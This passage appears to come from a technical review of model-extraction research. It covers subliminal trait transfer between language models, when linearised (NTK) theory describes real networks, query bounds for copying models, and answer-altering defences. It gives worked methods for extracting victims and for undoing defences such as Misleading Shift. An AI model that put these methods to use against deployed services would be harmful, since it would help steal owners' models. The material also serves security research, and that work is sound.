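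Transfer was statistically significant in every row, so none of these shared properties is necessary for it. But it was much stronger when teacher and student came from the same trained model, which is the theorem's condition. Sharing only the random initial weights helped in Pythia and made no clear difference in OLMo. The gains in the table exclude students that did not beat every control, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required training the students for so long that their general language ability declined.

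Other experiments on number sequences show a similar gap. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats generated a million sequences. After training on them, a Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings, while a Llama student did so in only a few percent, with one run per setting. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill and found no transfer to a student with a different base model. After training on a skilled teacher's unrelated answers, the student scored 9.5% on counting letters, against 9.3% for its control, although direct training raised the same model to 80.9%.

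Two studies offer explanations for the gap. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that an instruction to love cats acts much like adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. Different models represent the same concept by different vectors, so numbers shaped by one model's vector have little effect on another model. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, attribute the effect to arbitrary connections in the weights that teacher and student share. When they added the same random noise to the weights of both, the student's gain in preference became 1.9 times as large in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as large in a Llama model. Noise should weaken meaningful associations, so this result supports their view. Unlike Blank and colleagues,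 they found that students of instructed teachers did not learn anything resembling a fixed vector.

Sharing initial weights can matter less when the student sees more of the teacher's output. When Tang and colleagues gave students the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, animal preferences also passed between different models, with no consistent advantage for pairs from the same model. Those probabilities include the animals' names, so they can reveal the preference directly. In a version that used only the teacher's ten or so most likely words, removing the animal names stopped almost all transfer from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one. Some transfer remained between copies of the same model, although other words related to the animals may have carried it.

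### When attackers can share the victim's start

A copy can most plausibly start from the same weights as the victim when the victim's owner fine-tuned a public checkpoint, a set of trained weights that anyone can download. Many image classifiers and specialised language models are made this way. An attacker who identifies the checkpoint has nearly all the victim's initial weights.

The two networks' initial weights are only nearly the same because an owner who needs new classes usually replaces the output layer. If the new layer starts at random values, the attacker doesn't know them, and v₀ − s₀ is not zero. If it starts at zero, both networks have the same initial weights.

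The initial weights of the copy's output layer make no difference in the common case where the victim's owner froze the public layers and trained only the output layer. The attacker can run the public layers on any input to compute the d numbers that enter the secret output layer. The victim is a linear model of those numbers, so d + 1 suitable queries with exact class scores reveal the layer completely, as in the simplest attack on a linear model.

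The benefit of a shared checkpoint is harder to measure when the owner trains all the layers. In Oliynyk and colleagues' experiments, surrogates that started from ImageNet weights copied the ImageNet-based victim more faithfully than surrogates trained from scratch, but the two groups also differed in architecture and in the quality of their starting weights.

An attacker who knows the architecture of a model trained privately from random weights still doesn't know its initial weights, and even the random seed would be of limited use without the same data order and arithmetic. Similarly, a laboratory that trains its own model on Claude's answers can't start from Claude's weights, because they are unpublished. The experiments with number sequences suggest that such a model would learn little from unrelated answers, but a laboratory that wants coding skills can ask Claude for code and train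 on that.

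## When does the linear approximation describe real networks?

The linear theory of extraction applies only if training moves the weights so little that the Taylor expansion stays accurate. Neither over-parameterisation (having more weights than the training data require) nor wide layers guarantee this, although people often take them as signs of it. The two-weight network f(x) = a·w·x is over-parameterised if it trains on a single example, because it has two weights and only one equation to satisfy. But it is as narrow as a network can be, and fitting the example may require large changes to both weights.

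Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call training lazy when a network stays close to its linearised version throughout. They argue that laziness depends less on the number of weights than on the scale of the network's output.

### Wide networks whose weights move

The toy network has m hidden units, whose weights start at +1 or −1, and it divides the sum of the products aᵢwᵢ by √m. With 10,000 units, raising the output by 1 at x = 1 requires each weight to move by only 0.005. If the network divided by m instead, with the same width and initial weights, each unit would contribute less to the output, and every weight would have to move by about 0.5, however wide the network is.

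The larger moves also change the kernel. With the divisor m, the kernel grows by about 25% as the output rises by 1, and widening the network does not reduce this growth. With the divisor √m, the kernel changes by about 0.01% at 10,000 units.

Chizat and colleagues proved a general version of this result for two-layer networks with smooth units, where the output is the sum over the units multiplied by a factor α. If the initial weights are random and each unit's output averages zero, training becomes lazy as the width m grows, provided that mα grows without limit. This condition holds for α = 1/√m, since mα is then √m. With α = 1/m, mα stays at 1, and the network instead approaches the mean-field limit, in which the units' weights still move during training.

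In feature learning, the units move and the gradients φ(x) change with them, so the data influence which inputs the network treats as similar. A lazy network keeps the similarities it had at random initialisation and only learns how to combine them.

The divisor also affects how much two randomly initialized networks differ. At x = 1, the toy network's untrained output is typically about 1 in size with the divisor √m, but only about 0.01 with the divisor m and 10,000 units. The mismatch between the victim's and surrogate's initial functions therefore shrinks with width under the divisor m, while in the linear theory it remains even at infinite width.

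A network can also be lazy without being wide if its output is multiplied by a large constant. An example is f(x) = α(a·w − 1)x, with both weights starting at 1 so that the initial output is zero. To raise the output at x = 1 by 1 when α = 1, each weight must rise by 0.41, and the product of the two changes, which the linear approximation ignores, supplies 17% of the increase. When α = 100, each weight must rise by 0.005, and the product supplies 0.25%.

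For squared loss, Chizat and colleagues give a test for laziness. Training is lazy if

(distance to the target) × (curvature) / (slope)²

is much less than 1, where slope and curvature are the sizes of the output's first and second derivatives with respect to the weights. Multiplying the output by α multiplies both derivatives by α, so the ratio shrinks in proportion to 1/α as long as the distance to the target stays the same. In the two-weight example it equals 1/(2α).

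One of their experiments amounts to a small extraction attack. The victim had 100 inputs and three hidden units. The surrogate had 50 hidden units and trained on the victim's full outputs for 1,000 random queries. It copied the victim best when its initial weights were small. Larger initial weights made its training lazier, and its test error rose until it levelled off at the error of the linearised network. In a related test, wider surrogates generalised poorly with the divisor √m, but their test error stayed close to zero with the divisor m.

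### How far the kernel moves in image classifiers

Chizat and colleagues tested whether lazy training could explain the accuracy of practical networks. They trained widened image classifiers on CIFAR-10, once in the usual way and once with the output scaled up by ten million, which made the networks behave like linearised ones.

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, usual training | 99.9% | 89.7% |
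| VGG-11, linearised | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet, usual training | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet, linearised | 55.0% | 56.7% |

Two models whose accuracies differ by 28 percentage points must disagree on at least 28% of the test images. The linearised VGG-11 is therefore a poor approximation of the ordinary one.

The linearised networks also did badly on their training images, which a linear model with so many weights should in principle fit exactly. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, which makes gradient descent progress very slowly in some directions. Part of the gap therefore exists because training was incomplete. They cite a specially designed linearised network that reached 77.4%, and leave open whether linearised networks could become competitive.

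In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) tracked the kernel through ordinary training, mainly in ResNet20, which the MRC experiments also used. The kernel changed fastest in the first two or three epochs (passes through the data), then kept changing at a slow, steady rate.

They also measured how those changes affected the error. They trained a network normally up to a chosen epoch, linearised it there, and continued with linearised training. Linearising after three or four epochs gave at most a third of the error of linearising at the start. When they linearised after 30 to 90 of the full 200 epochs, the network did about as well as the fully trained one. A linear approximation can therefore work well for a real classifier if it starts from partly trained weights, but the extraction theorems linearise at the initial weights.

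Since the theory also assumes tiny training steps, Fort and colleagues repeated the comparison with a very low learning rate for the nonlinear network. The nonlinear network still outperformed linearised training when the comparison began in the first few epochs, so large steps don't explain the whole difference.

Another experiment by Fort and colleagues helps explain why sharing only the initial weights didn't help Jagielski and colleagues' surrogate. They duplicated a network at different points in training, then trained the two copies with the data in different random orders. When they duplicated it at the start, the copies settled into separate regions of low loss. When they duplicated it after two or three epochs, the copies ended up in the same region and made more similar predictions. An attacker who starts from the public checkpoint behind a fine-tuned victim is in a position more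 like that of the later copies, although both of those copies trained on the same data and true classes.

The linear theory describes some real networks well. In *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, Tsilivis and Kempe (2022) trained wide two-layer networks with a small learning rate. They used the kernel and the training data, but not the trained weights, to calculate small changes to images that fooled the trained networks. They also cite evidence that the kernel changes substantially when networks are trained with larger learning rates.

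### A test with 10,000 hidden units

Ordinary classifiers may be too narrow for the theory, so Liu, Tai and colleagues (*Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, 2025) tested networks with one and two hidden layers of 10,000 units each. They used a regression task with squared loss because the theorem that trained networks are equivalent to kernel regression requires both.

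In each of 50 trials, they generated 1,000 inputs of 15 numbers each, scaled each input to length 1, and drew target values from a Gaussian process whose covariance was the NTK of a one-layer network. They trained on two-thirds of the data and measured the root-mean-square error on the rest.

| Predictor | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.207 | 0.192 |
| Kernel regression, NTK as they derived it | 0.063 | 0.063 |
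| Kernel regression, NTK of Jacot and colleagues | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Kernel regression, NTK without bias terms | 0.081 | 0.084 |
| Kernel regression, kernel of the untrained network | 0.063 | 0.064 |

The networks' errors were about three times those of the matching kernels. A second layer lowered the network's error by 7% but barely changed the results for the kernels with bias terms. Even the Laplace kernel, which has no connection to neural networks, had an error of 0.104. Liu and colleagues concluded that the equivalence between networks and kernels does not hold well in practice.

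The gap is large, but the experiment doesn't show which assumption failed. One difference is that a trained network keeps part of its random initial output, which kernel regression leaves out. If the networks started with the random weights that the NTK formula assumes, this part would on average at most double kernel regression's squared error, to about 0.09, which leaves most of the gap unexplained.

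Unfinished training could explain more of it. In a linearised network, gradient descent learns each eigenvector of the kernel matrix at its own speed. According to the formula that Tsilivis and Kempe use, the share learned after time t is

1 − e^(−ηλt),

where η is the learning rate and λ the eigenvalue. Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues take a long time. Liu and colleagues ran 3,000 epochs for the one-layer network and 6,000 for the two-layer network, at a learning rate of 0.002, but their tables give only test errors, so a reader can't tell how closely the networks fitted the training data. Comparing each network with the kernel prediction for the same training time, and subtracting its initial output, would be a fairer test.

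They also argue that the untrained network's kernel should not predict as well as the NTK, because an untrained network has learned nothing. This doesn't follow, because kernel regression learns from the training data whichever kernel it uses, and kernels that measure similarity in much the same way make similar predictions.

### Logits that keep growing

Most classifiers train with cross-entropy loss, which poses a problem for the linear approximation even in very wide networks, because the weights keep moving as training continues. If z is the logit in favour of the true class, the loss on a two-class example is ln(1 + e^(−z)). This is 0.0067 at z = 5 and 0.000045 at z = 10, and it never reaches zero, so increasing z always lowers the loss. For a linearised network with one training example, z eventually grows like the logarithm of the training time, so training ten times longer adds about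 2.3 to the logit.

Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, proved that this eventually breaks the approximation. They considered fully connected networks, with and without connections that skip layers, trained on n two-class examples with fixed classes as targets. Let λ₀ be the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel on the training inputs. At any finite width, the network's actual kernel at some point in training differs from the infinite-width kernel by at least

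λ₀ / (2n²)

for some pair of inputs.

The proof is by contradiction. If the kernel stayed close to its fixed limit forever, its smallest eigenvalue would stay above some positive number, and training would drive the loss to zero. That would require the logits on the training inputs to grow without bound, which can only happen if some weights do too. In these networks, the kernel would then also grow without bound, so it couldn't have stayed close to its limit.

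The theorem is weaker than Yu and colleagues' statement that NTK theory does not apply to classification. The bound doesn't shrink with width, but it is tiny for large datasets. With 50,000 examples, it is λ₀ divided by five billion, which is too small to affect any prediction. Yu and colleagues also note that a wide network's kernel stays close to the limit early in training, and model owners eventually stop training. Their experiments show much larger changes than the theorem guarantees, but only after very long training. One trained a network of width 500 for 100,000 epochs to separate odd from even handwritten digits. No one has proved that the kernel grows to infinity.

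The victim usually trains on true classes, so both its logits and the length of its weight change depend on when its owner stopped training. The supervision complexity Q grows with the logits, so it also depends on the stopping time, although MRC limits this growth by using probabilities.

A surrogate trained on full-output answers doesn't have this problem because, as Ji and Zhu point out, its loss has a minimum at a finite logit. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the surrogate's logit is the surrogate's probability minus the victim's, which is zero when the two logits are equal. But with label-only answers, the targets are 0 and 1 again, so the surrogate's logits can grow as the victim's did.

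### What a moving kernel does to the extraction theory

The guarantee of a perfect copy from the victim's training inputs holds only if the kernel stays fixed. If the gradients change during training, the victim's weight change usually leaves the span of the initial gradients. For example, suppose f(x) = a·w·x starts at a = 1 and w = 2 and trains on the single input x = 1. Its gradient with respect to (a, w) is (w, a), which is initially (2, 1). Adding half of this gradient moves the weights to (2, 2.5), where the gradient is (2.5, 2). After another step, the total weight change is no longer a multiple of (2, 1), so an attacker who queries the training input and fits a linearised surrogate can't reproduce it.

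The kernel from the end of the victim's training describes a real classifier much better than the initial kernel does, but an attacker would need the victim's weights to compute it. An attacker who knows only the architecture can compute only the infinite-width kernel or the kernel of a random initialization.

However, an attacker doesn't need the victim's kernel, because an ordinary surrogate is a nonlinear network that learns its own features from the victim's answers. It can therefore need a different number of queries than a kernel method.

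### A victim that looks in one direction

A victim that depends on a single direction in its input space shows how far apart the two numbers can be. Let the victim take d = 100 numbers and return

f(x) = g(w·x), with g(t) = t³ − 3t,

where the secret vector w has length 1. The victim projects its input onto w and applies a cubic to the result.

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, proved a lower bound that covers this victim, under three main conditions:

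- The queries are independent random points, spread uniformly over a sphere of radius √d.
- The kernel is rotationally invariant, so that rotating both inputs together leaves its value unchanged. The NTK of a wide fully connected network with independent, zero-mean Gaussian initial weights satisfies this condition.
- The dimension d is large. The theorem describes the limit as d grows, so at d = 100 it gives only an order of magnitude.

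Under these conditions, a kernel method with noticeably fewer than d³ queries (a million for d = 100) cannot predict this victim better than a model that always outputs zero. The bound is on squared error, so it doesn't directly imply a fidelity gap for a victim that returns only the sign of f(x).

The d³ comes from counting the degree-three terms of a polynomial in d variables. A rotationally invariant kernel treats all directions alike, so it can't exploit the victim's dependence on only one. It has to learn the victim as if it were an arbitrary cubic polynomial, which in 100 variables has 171,700 terms of degree three. Ghorbani and colleagues also proved that kernel regression with a suitable penalty can learn such cubics once the number of queries is well above d³.

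The choice of cubic also matters. If g were t³, the victim would be the sum of a linear part, 3t, and a cubic part, t³ − 3t. The linear part accounts for about 60% of the mean squared output, and a kernel method can learn it with somewhat more than d queries. Only the remaining 40% requires about d³ queries.

An attacker who can choose the queries, gets exact answers and suspects that the victim has this form needs far fewer. The attacker picks a starting point x₀ and queries it, then queries 100 more points, each of which adds a small number h to one coordinate of x₀. For coordinate i,

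(f(x₀ + h·eᵢ) − f(x₀)) / h ≈ g′(w·x₀)·wᵢ,

where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and g′ is the slope of g. The slope is the same for every coordinate, so these 101 answers give w up to a common factor, and rescaling the result to length 1 gives the direction of w up to its sign. The slope must not be zero at x₀, but a random starting point satisfies this with probability one.

For example, take two inputs instead of 100, with w = (0.6, 0.8), x₀ = (0, 0) and h = 0.001. The three answers are 0, about −0.0018 and about −0.0024. Dividing the differences by h gives (−1.8, −2.4), which rescales to (−0.6, −0.8). The wrong sign doesn't matter because the attacker then fits the function along this line and finds −t³ + 3t, which gives the same outputs. A cubic has four coefficients, so four more queries at different points on the line determine it.

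With 100 inputs, the attack takes 105 queries. The kernel analysis suggests roughly 100,000 to 1 million, which is too high by a factor of about a thousand or more.

The attack depends on precise outputs. If the victim in the two-input example rounds its outputs to three decimals, both small outputs become −0.002, and the attacker's estimated direction is off by about 8 degrees. Raising h to 0.1 reduces the error to about 0.1 degrees, because the differences are much larger than the rounding error. But if h is too large, the curvature of g distorts the differences.

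The attacker here has two advantages over the kernel method, because it chooses its queries and correctly guesses the victim's form. Another example from Ghorbani and colleagues uses random queries instead. The victim is a single neuron σ(w·x), with a known activation function σ that is not a polynomial. If the number of queries is any fixed power of d, a rotationally invariant kernel method still misses the part of σ above a certain degree. Ghorbani and colleagues cite a proof that gradient descent on a surrogate with one neuron learns such a victim efficiently. This surrogate does better because it can turn its weight vector towards w, which a linearised surrogate can't do.

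Real victim networks have many units and no such simple formula, so the 105 queries don't indicate how many would be needed to extract them. The example shows only that a lower bound for kernel methods doesn't apply to all attackers.

### Large surrogates for small victims

In the linear theory, an over-parameterised surrogate can fit every answer from the victim while its weights stay near their initial values. *Expand-and-Cluster* (2023) instead uses over-parameterisation to help the surrogate's units move towards those of a smaller victim.

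A surrogate with exactly as many hidden units as the victim can get stuck during training, with two of its units fitting the same victim unit and none fitting another. A larger surrogate has spare units, so it is more likely to fit the victim's answers perfectly, but its weights are harder to interpret. For example, if the victim contains the unit 2·max(0, x), a larger surrogate might reproduce it with two units, 0.5·max(0, x) and 1.5·max(0, x), and might also contain a pair of units that cancel each other out.

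The method trains several large surrogates from different random starts and compares the incoming weights of all their hidden units. If a unit reproduces part of the victim, its weights point in the same direction as those of a matching unit in every other surrogate, so these units form clusters. The weight directions of leftover units vary between surrogates. The attacker keeps one unit from each consistent cluster, which gives a network of about the victim's size.

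In one test, the victim had four inputs and four hidden units, and the attacker trained 80 surrogates with 4, 8, 16 or 32 hidden units. The method reached zero loss with mildly over-parameterised surrogates. Across trained victims, the reconstructed networks had almost exactly the right number of units, and their logits differed from the victims' by about 0.0001. The method also worked on a victim with three hidden layers of 30 units each, trained on handwritten digits. It failed to identify a small fraction of the victims, and it needs class probabilities, not just labels.

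This method would fail with lazy surrogates, because their units would stay near their random starting points and not cluster around the victim's units. Chizat and colleagues illustrated the difference with a victim that had two inputs and three hidden units. They trained two surrogates, each with 20 units, on 15 queries, and both fitted the victim's answers almost perfectly. The units of the surrogate with small initial weights moved to line up with the directions of the victim's three units. The lazy surrogate's units hardly moved, and its weights did not reveal the victim's units.

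## How many queries does an approximate copy need, and can altered answers raise the number?

The example of the single-direction victim shows that the number of queries needed depends on what the attacker assumes about the victim. Statisticians deal with this by fixing a class of possible victims and asking how well the best attack does against the hardest one. *Model Privacy* (Wang, Yang and Ding, 2025) applies this approach to extraction. It treats copying as estimating an unknown function f from n queries and their answers. The answer to query xᵢ is f(xᵢ) + eᵢ, where the owner chooses the alteration eᵢ, possibly after seeing all the queries.

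The framework measures three quantities:

- The stealing error of an attack is the expected squared difference between the copy's output and the victim's at a random input, for the hardest victim in the class.
- The privacy level is the smallest stealing error that any permitted attack can achieve with n queries.
- The utility loss is the average squared difference between the answers the owner returns and the victim's true outputs. It measures the harm to ordinary customers.

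Most of the theorems assume that attackers and customers draw their queries independently from the same distribution and submit them in one batch. The owner then cannot tell the two groups apart. Any change to the answers affects both, so a useful defence must harm the copy more than the service.

### Smooth victims and the cost of dimension

One class in the framework contains every function of d inputs, each between 0 and 1, whose output cannot change too abruptly:

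|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ C·|x − x′|^α.

Mathematicians call these Hölder functions. C limits the size of the changes, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the smoothness. With α = 1, the function's slope never exceeds C.

If the owner returns exact answers, the privacy level is of order

n^(−2α/d).

An attacker can spread the queries over a grid and copy each answer to the surrounding inputs. If neighbouring grid points are a distance h apart, the error is at most about C·h^α, and filling d dimensions at that spacing takes about h^(−d) queries. No attack improves on this rate, because a victim can have a small bump in any gap between queries, and the answers are the same whether the bump points up, down or is missing.

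With α = 1, halving the spacing divides the squared error by 4. Ignoring constants, this takes 4 times as many queries in two dimensions and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many in ten. For CIFAR-10 photographs, which consist of 3,072 numbers each, the factor would be 2³⁰⁷², a number with 925 digits. But in experiments by Oliynyk and colleagues, surrogates reached over 90% fidelity on such photographs with 45,000 queries. Trained classifiers are evidently much easier to copy than the hardest Hölder function, so these rates describe the accuracy an attacker is guaranteed when the only assumption is smoothness.

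### What independent noise costs the attacker

The simplest alteration is to add an independent random number with variance σ² to each answer. The privacy level becomes

(σ²/n)^(2α/(2α + d)),

provided σ² is at least of order n^(−2α/d). Smaller noise makes no difference to the rate, because the gaps between queries already cause larger errors.

Solving for n shows what the noise achieves. To reach a squared error of ε, the attacker needs about

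n ≈ (σ²/ε) · ε^(−d/(2α))

queries. The second factor is the number needed without noise, so independent noise multiplies the attacker's work by σ²/ε. With a variance of 0.01 and a target error of 0.001, for example, the attacker needs about ten times as many queries. Against a customer whose answers are now off by 0.1 on average, that is a modest gain.

Wang and colleagues also proved that, when the noise is large enough to matter, no way of choosing queries achieves a better rate than choosing them independently at random.

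The same kind of calculation can be used to decide whether stealing is worthwhile. An attacker who doesn't query the victim can collect data elsewhere, for example by paying people to label inputs. Such data contain noise of variance s², so exact answers from the victim reduce the number of data points needed by a factor of about s²/ε. This factor grows without limit as ε shrinks, and such an attack is called "potent" in this framework. If the owner adds noise of fixed variance σ² to the answers, the reduction is only about s²/σ², however good a copy the attacker wants.

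Noise is harder to average away when the alterations are correlated. In long-range correlated noise, the correlation between the alterations to queries i and j falls slowly, like |i − j|^(−γ) with γ between 0 and 1. The privacy level is then of order

(σ²/n)^(2α/(2α + d)) + σ²·n^(−γ).

The extra term is roughly the variance of the noise's average. That variance would be σ²/n for n independent values, but it is of order σ²/n^γ for these correlated ones, so the answers as a whole tend to be slightly too high or too low.

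With one input, α = 1, σ² = 0.01, γ = ¼ and 10,000 queries, independent noise gives an error of about 0.0001, and the correlation adds 0.001. With ten inputs, the gaps between the queries alone cause an error of about 0.16, so neither kind of noise affects the rate. For a fixed σ², the correlation term dominates only if γ is below 2α/(2α + d). With α = 1, this limit is 2/3 for one input and 1/6 for ten, so correlated noise largely loses its benefit in high dimensions unless the correlation fades extremely slowly.

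If all the queries arrive together, the owner can sort them and give neighbouring inputs similar noise, which local averaging won't remove. An attacker can prevent this by waiting for each answer before sending the next query, because the owner can then correlate the noise only over time.

### A constant shift

The most correlated way to alter answers is to add the same number to every one. The attacker then learns the shifted function, and its squared error never falls below the square of the shift, however many queries it sends. Wang and colleagues proved this for attackers who use k-nearest neighbours, a method that averages the k answers closest to each new input. Against these attackers, no defence with the same utility loss has a privacy level of a higher order.

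However, the privacy level only equals the utility loss. The thief gets the shifted function, which is what paying customers receive, so a rival service built on the copy would be as good as the original.

An attacker with outside information can also remove the shift easily. Suppose the shift is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25, and the attacker has 100 examples whose labels are unshifted but have noise with variance 1. The attacker can average the differences between these labels and the predictions of a copy that is accurate except for the shift. This average estimates the shift with a squared error of about 0.01.

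In label-only classification, the shift moves the class boundary. For victims whose boundary is a straight line or plane through the origin, Wang and colleagues proved that a shift gives a privacy level of the same order as the share of labels it changes, whichever learning algorithm the attacker uses to produce such a classifier. But the result concerns the victim that is hardest to copy, and others are not protected. Suppose the victim assigns class 1 when x₁ ≥ x₂, and the owner shifts this to x₁ + 0.1 ≥ x₂. For inputs spread evenly over the unit square, 9.5% of the labels change. The answers reveal a boundary that passes 0.1 above the origin, and an attacker who knows that the true boundary passes through the origin can slide it back. This correction fails when the true boundary cuts off only a thin sliver of the input space, because a small shift can then push the boundary out of the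 space and make every label the same.

Flipping labels at random is even less effective. If the owner flips fewer than half of them, the privacy level for these victims stays of order 1/n, the same as with no defence.

### Order Disguise and the attacker's method

A defence can do more damage if the owner knows how the attacker will process the answers. Order Disguise, designed by Wang and colleagues, works against an attacker who fits polynomials without knowing the victim's degree p. The attacker tries many degrees and picks the one that minimises the sum of the average squared misfit and a penalty that grows with the degree.

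After seeing the queries, the owner chooses a degree k above p and adds to each answer the value of a degree-k polynomial, scaled to the permitted utility loss. One part of this polynomial makes lower degrees fit so badly that the attacker's criterion selects k. The other part is proportional to xᵏ and makes the selected copy perform badly on new inputs.

For Gaussian inputs, the theorem guarantees a privacy level at least on the order of k² times the utility loss, where k = 4 ln n and n is the number of queries. At 1,000 queries, k² is about 760, but the theorem doesn't specify the constant factor. The utility loss must also be large enough to overcome the attacker's penalty on high degrees.

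This gain has limited value because it comes from large squared errors on rare inputs. A high power of x can be small at all the queries and very large beyond them. For example, 0.001·x⁸ is at most 0.256 for inputs between −2 and 2, but about 65.5 at x = 4. Under the theorem's condition on the input distribution, nearly all of the average squared value of such a power comes from inputs more extreme than any the attacker is likely to have queried. Fidelity counts each disagreement once, whatever its size, so the alteration might lower the copy's fidelity by little more than it already lowers the fidelity of the answers customers receive.

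The defence also depends on misleading the attacker about the victim's degree. An attacker who knows that the victim is quadratic can simply fit a quadratic, and a nearest-neighbour attacker doesn't select a degree. Because the polynomial depends on all the queries, the owner also needs to see the whole batch before answering.

Wang and colleagues also propose defences against attackers who use kernel regression or neural networks. The three-weight example from the linear theory shows why the pattern of alterations matters against these attackers too, since a linearised surrogate fits the alterations along with the true outputs. With exact answers at A and B, the surrogate's output at C was 0.33 too low. If the owner lowers both answers by 0.3, the error at C grows to 0.43. If the owner lowers the answer at A by 0.3 and raises the one at B by 0.3, the error grows to 0.63. Both patterns cause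 the same utility loss, but the second adds three times as much error. The owner has to know the surrogate's kernel to choose the most damaging pattern.

### What the experiments found

Wang and colleagues tested five ways of answering queries on the quadratic victim (2x − 1)², with 20 to 500 queries and 100 repetitions of each setting. Without a defence, 20 queries were enough for a perfect copy. Adding independent noise made little difference. Long-range correlated noise protected the model better, and a constant shift was more effective still. Order Disguise was the only defence whose privacy level exceeded its utility loss.

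In the comparison across query counts, the utility loss was 0.25, about the mean square of the victim's own output. A customer would receive answers typically off by 0.5 when the true values lie between 0 and 1. With 100 queries and utility losses from 0.01 to 1, Order Disguise was still the only defence whose gain exceeded its utility loss.

Their more realistic test used a language-model classifier of toxic comments, trained on 159,566 sentences. The attacker sent it 1,000 to 5,000 sentences and trained a small network on the probabilities it returned. Two published defences that perturb the probabilities, and a third that shuffles them at random, gave limited protection. The researchers' own defence, Misleading Shift, adds a constant to the log-probability of whichever class is most common among the queries, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The resulting copies put nearly every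 sentence in the same class.

That attacker trained on the answers as given. An attacker who suspected the defence could try to reverse it, because the shift moves every two-class logit by the same amount. Suppose the victim gives a sentence a 90% probability of being toxic, and the owner adds 3 to the log-probability of "normal". The reported probability of "toxic" falls to 31%, so the copy learns to label the sentence normal. But the shift doesn't change how the sentences rank from most to least toxic, so moving the copy's threshold from 50% to about 5% restores the victim's labels. A few sentences with known labels could help the attacker find that threshold.

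### When chosen queries beat random ones

Choosing queries doesn't improve the rate for Hölder functions because each answer gives information only about the function near that query. For more restricted classes of victim models, a single answer can rule out half of the possible models.

Suppose a victim model labels numbers between 0 and 1 as "low" or "high" using a secret threshold. An attacker can query 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer, and keep halving the remaining interval. Nine labels locate the threshold to within 0.001. With random queries, the attacker estimates the threshold as the midpoint between the highest "low" input and the lowest "high" one, and needs about 500 labels for an average error of 0.001. To reach one millionth, the attacker needs 19 labels with halving and about 500,000 with random queries.

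In *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018), Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues pointed out that machine-learning researchers had already studied this problem as active learning, usually to reduce human labelling. Extraction is closest to query synthesis, the form of active learning in which the algorithm may invent inputs. Human annotators can find such inputs hard to label, but a prediction service labels any input it receives.

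For linear classifiers with d inputs, the standard guarantee for random examples requires about d/ε labels to reach error ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. Active learning needs about d·log(1/ε) labels for some input distributions, including Gaussians. With d = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is roughly 10,000 labels for random examples and several hundred for active learning, ignoring constants.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues measured success for these classifiers by the distance between the true and recovered weight vectors, both scaled to length 1. Unlike fidelity, this distance doesn't depend on the input distribution. If inputs point in all directions equally often, a distance of 0.1 means the copy and the original disagree on about 3.2% of them. If most inputs lie close to the boundary, the same distance can mean far more disagreement.

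Their attacks extracted most linear classifiers with $0.09 worth of queries at Amazon's prices. When the service flipped labels at random, the cost rose about 40-fold to $3.65, which is still trivial. Against kernel support vector machines, a type of nonlinear classifier, their attack was 5 to 224 times as efficient as an earlier adaptive one. For decision trees, it was only about as efficient as existing attacks but needed no information beyond the labels.

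Altering answers according to the query resisted active learning better, but Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that ordinary learning from random examples could still defeat one such defence. They suggested that an owner might have to give up accuracy to prevent extraction.

### What the attacker already has

Active learning also gives a reason to doubt some reported attacks. If extraction is a form of active learning, an attack that copies a complex network with a thousand queries should also let researchers train such a network on a thousand well-chosen labels. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) notes that active-learning researchers report less impressive results. It argues that the attacks' apparent efficiency comes mostly from the data that experimenters give the attackers, so published results drastically overestimate what the queries contribute. It recommends focusing on attackers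 who start with little or no data (0 to 5%).

The toxic-comment experiment shows how hard it can be to separate the two contributions. Wang and colleagues price a query and a human label at one cent each. At those prices, the victim's training labels cost over $1,000, while $10 worth of queries produced a copy with 90% of its performance. But $10 would also buy 1,000 human labels for the same sentences. The published comparison includes the victim and a coin-flipping classifier, but no surrogate trained on human labels, so it can't show how much the attacker gained by querying. The attacker's queries also came from the victim's training dataset, and its surrogate used an existing language model to represent the sentences. With sentences from a different dataset, a similar copy cost about $50.

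The same question applies to attacks that use only artificial inputs. Oliynyk and colleagues call their attack with artificial images data-free, and report that it matched earlier data-free attacks with about a hundredth as many queries. But they generated those images with Stable Diffusion to resemble the victim's domain, and some of the surrogates started from ImageNet weights, so the attacker benefited from a great deal of other people's data even without any original images.

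The factor s²/ε helps to reconcile this objection with the framework. The number of data points saved by exact answers grows without limit only as the target error shrinks to zero. With natural noise of variance 0.1, a copy with a squared error of 0.001 needs about a hundredth as many queries as natural data points. For a copy with a squared error of 0.1, the estimated saving disappears, and an attacker who already holds labelled data has little reason to query. An attacker with only unlabelled data still saves on labelling, by an amount that depends on the price of a query.

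The calculation also assumes that natural data are centred on the victim's function, so the victim's answers differ from natural data only in having no noise. A real victim makes mistakes that natural data don't reveal. An attacker who only wants an accurate model doesn't need to copy those mistakes, but one who wants to find where the victim fails has to query it.

### Defences that only watch the queries

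An owner can also examine the queries and block customers who seem to be copying the model, instead of altering answers. The framework excludes this defence by assuming that attackers and customers send the same kind of queries, but an attacker who searches for a threshold by repeatedly halving the range sends an easily recognisable sequence. If a monitor could force everyone to send ordinary random inputs, attackers could no longer choose their queries to suit the attack, and the model would be safe whenever learning it from random examples is computationally hard.

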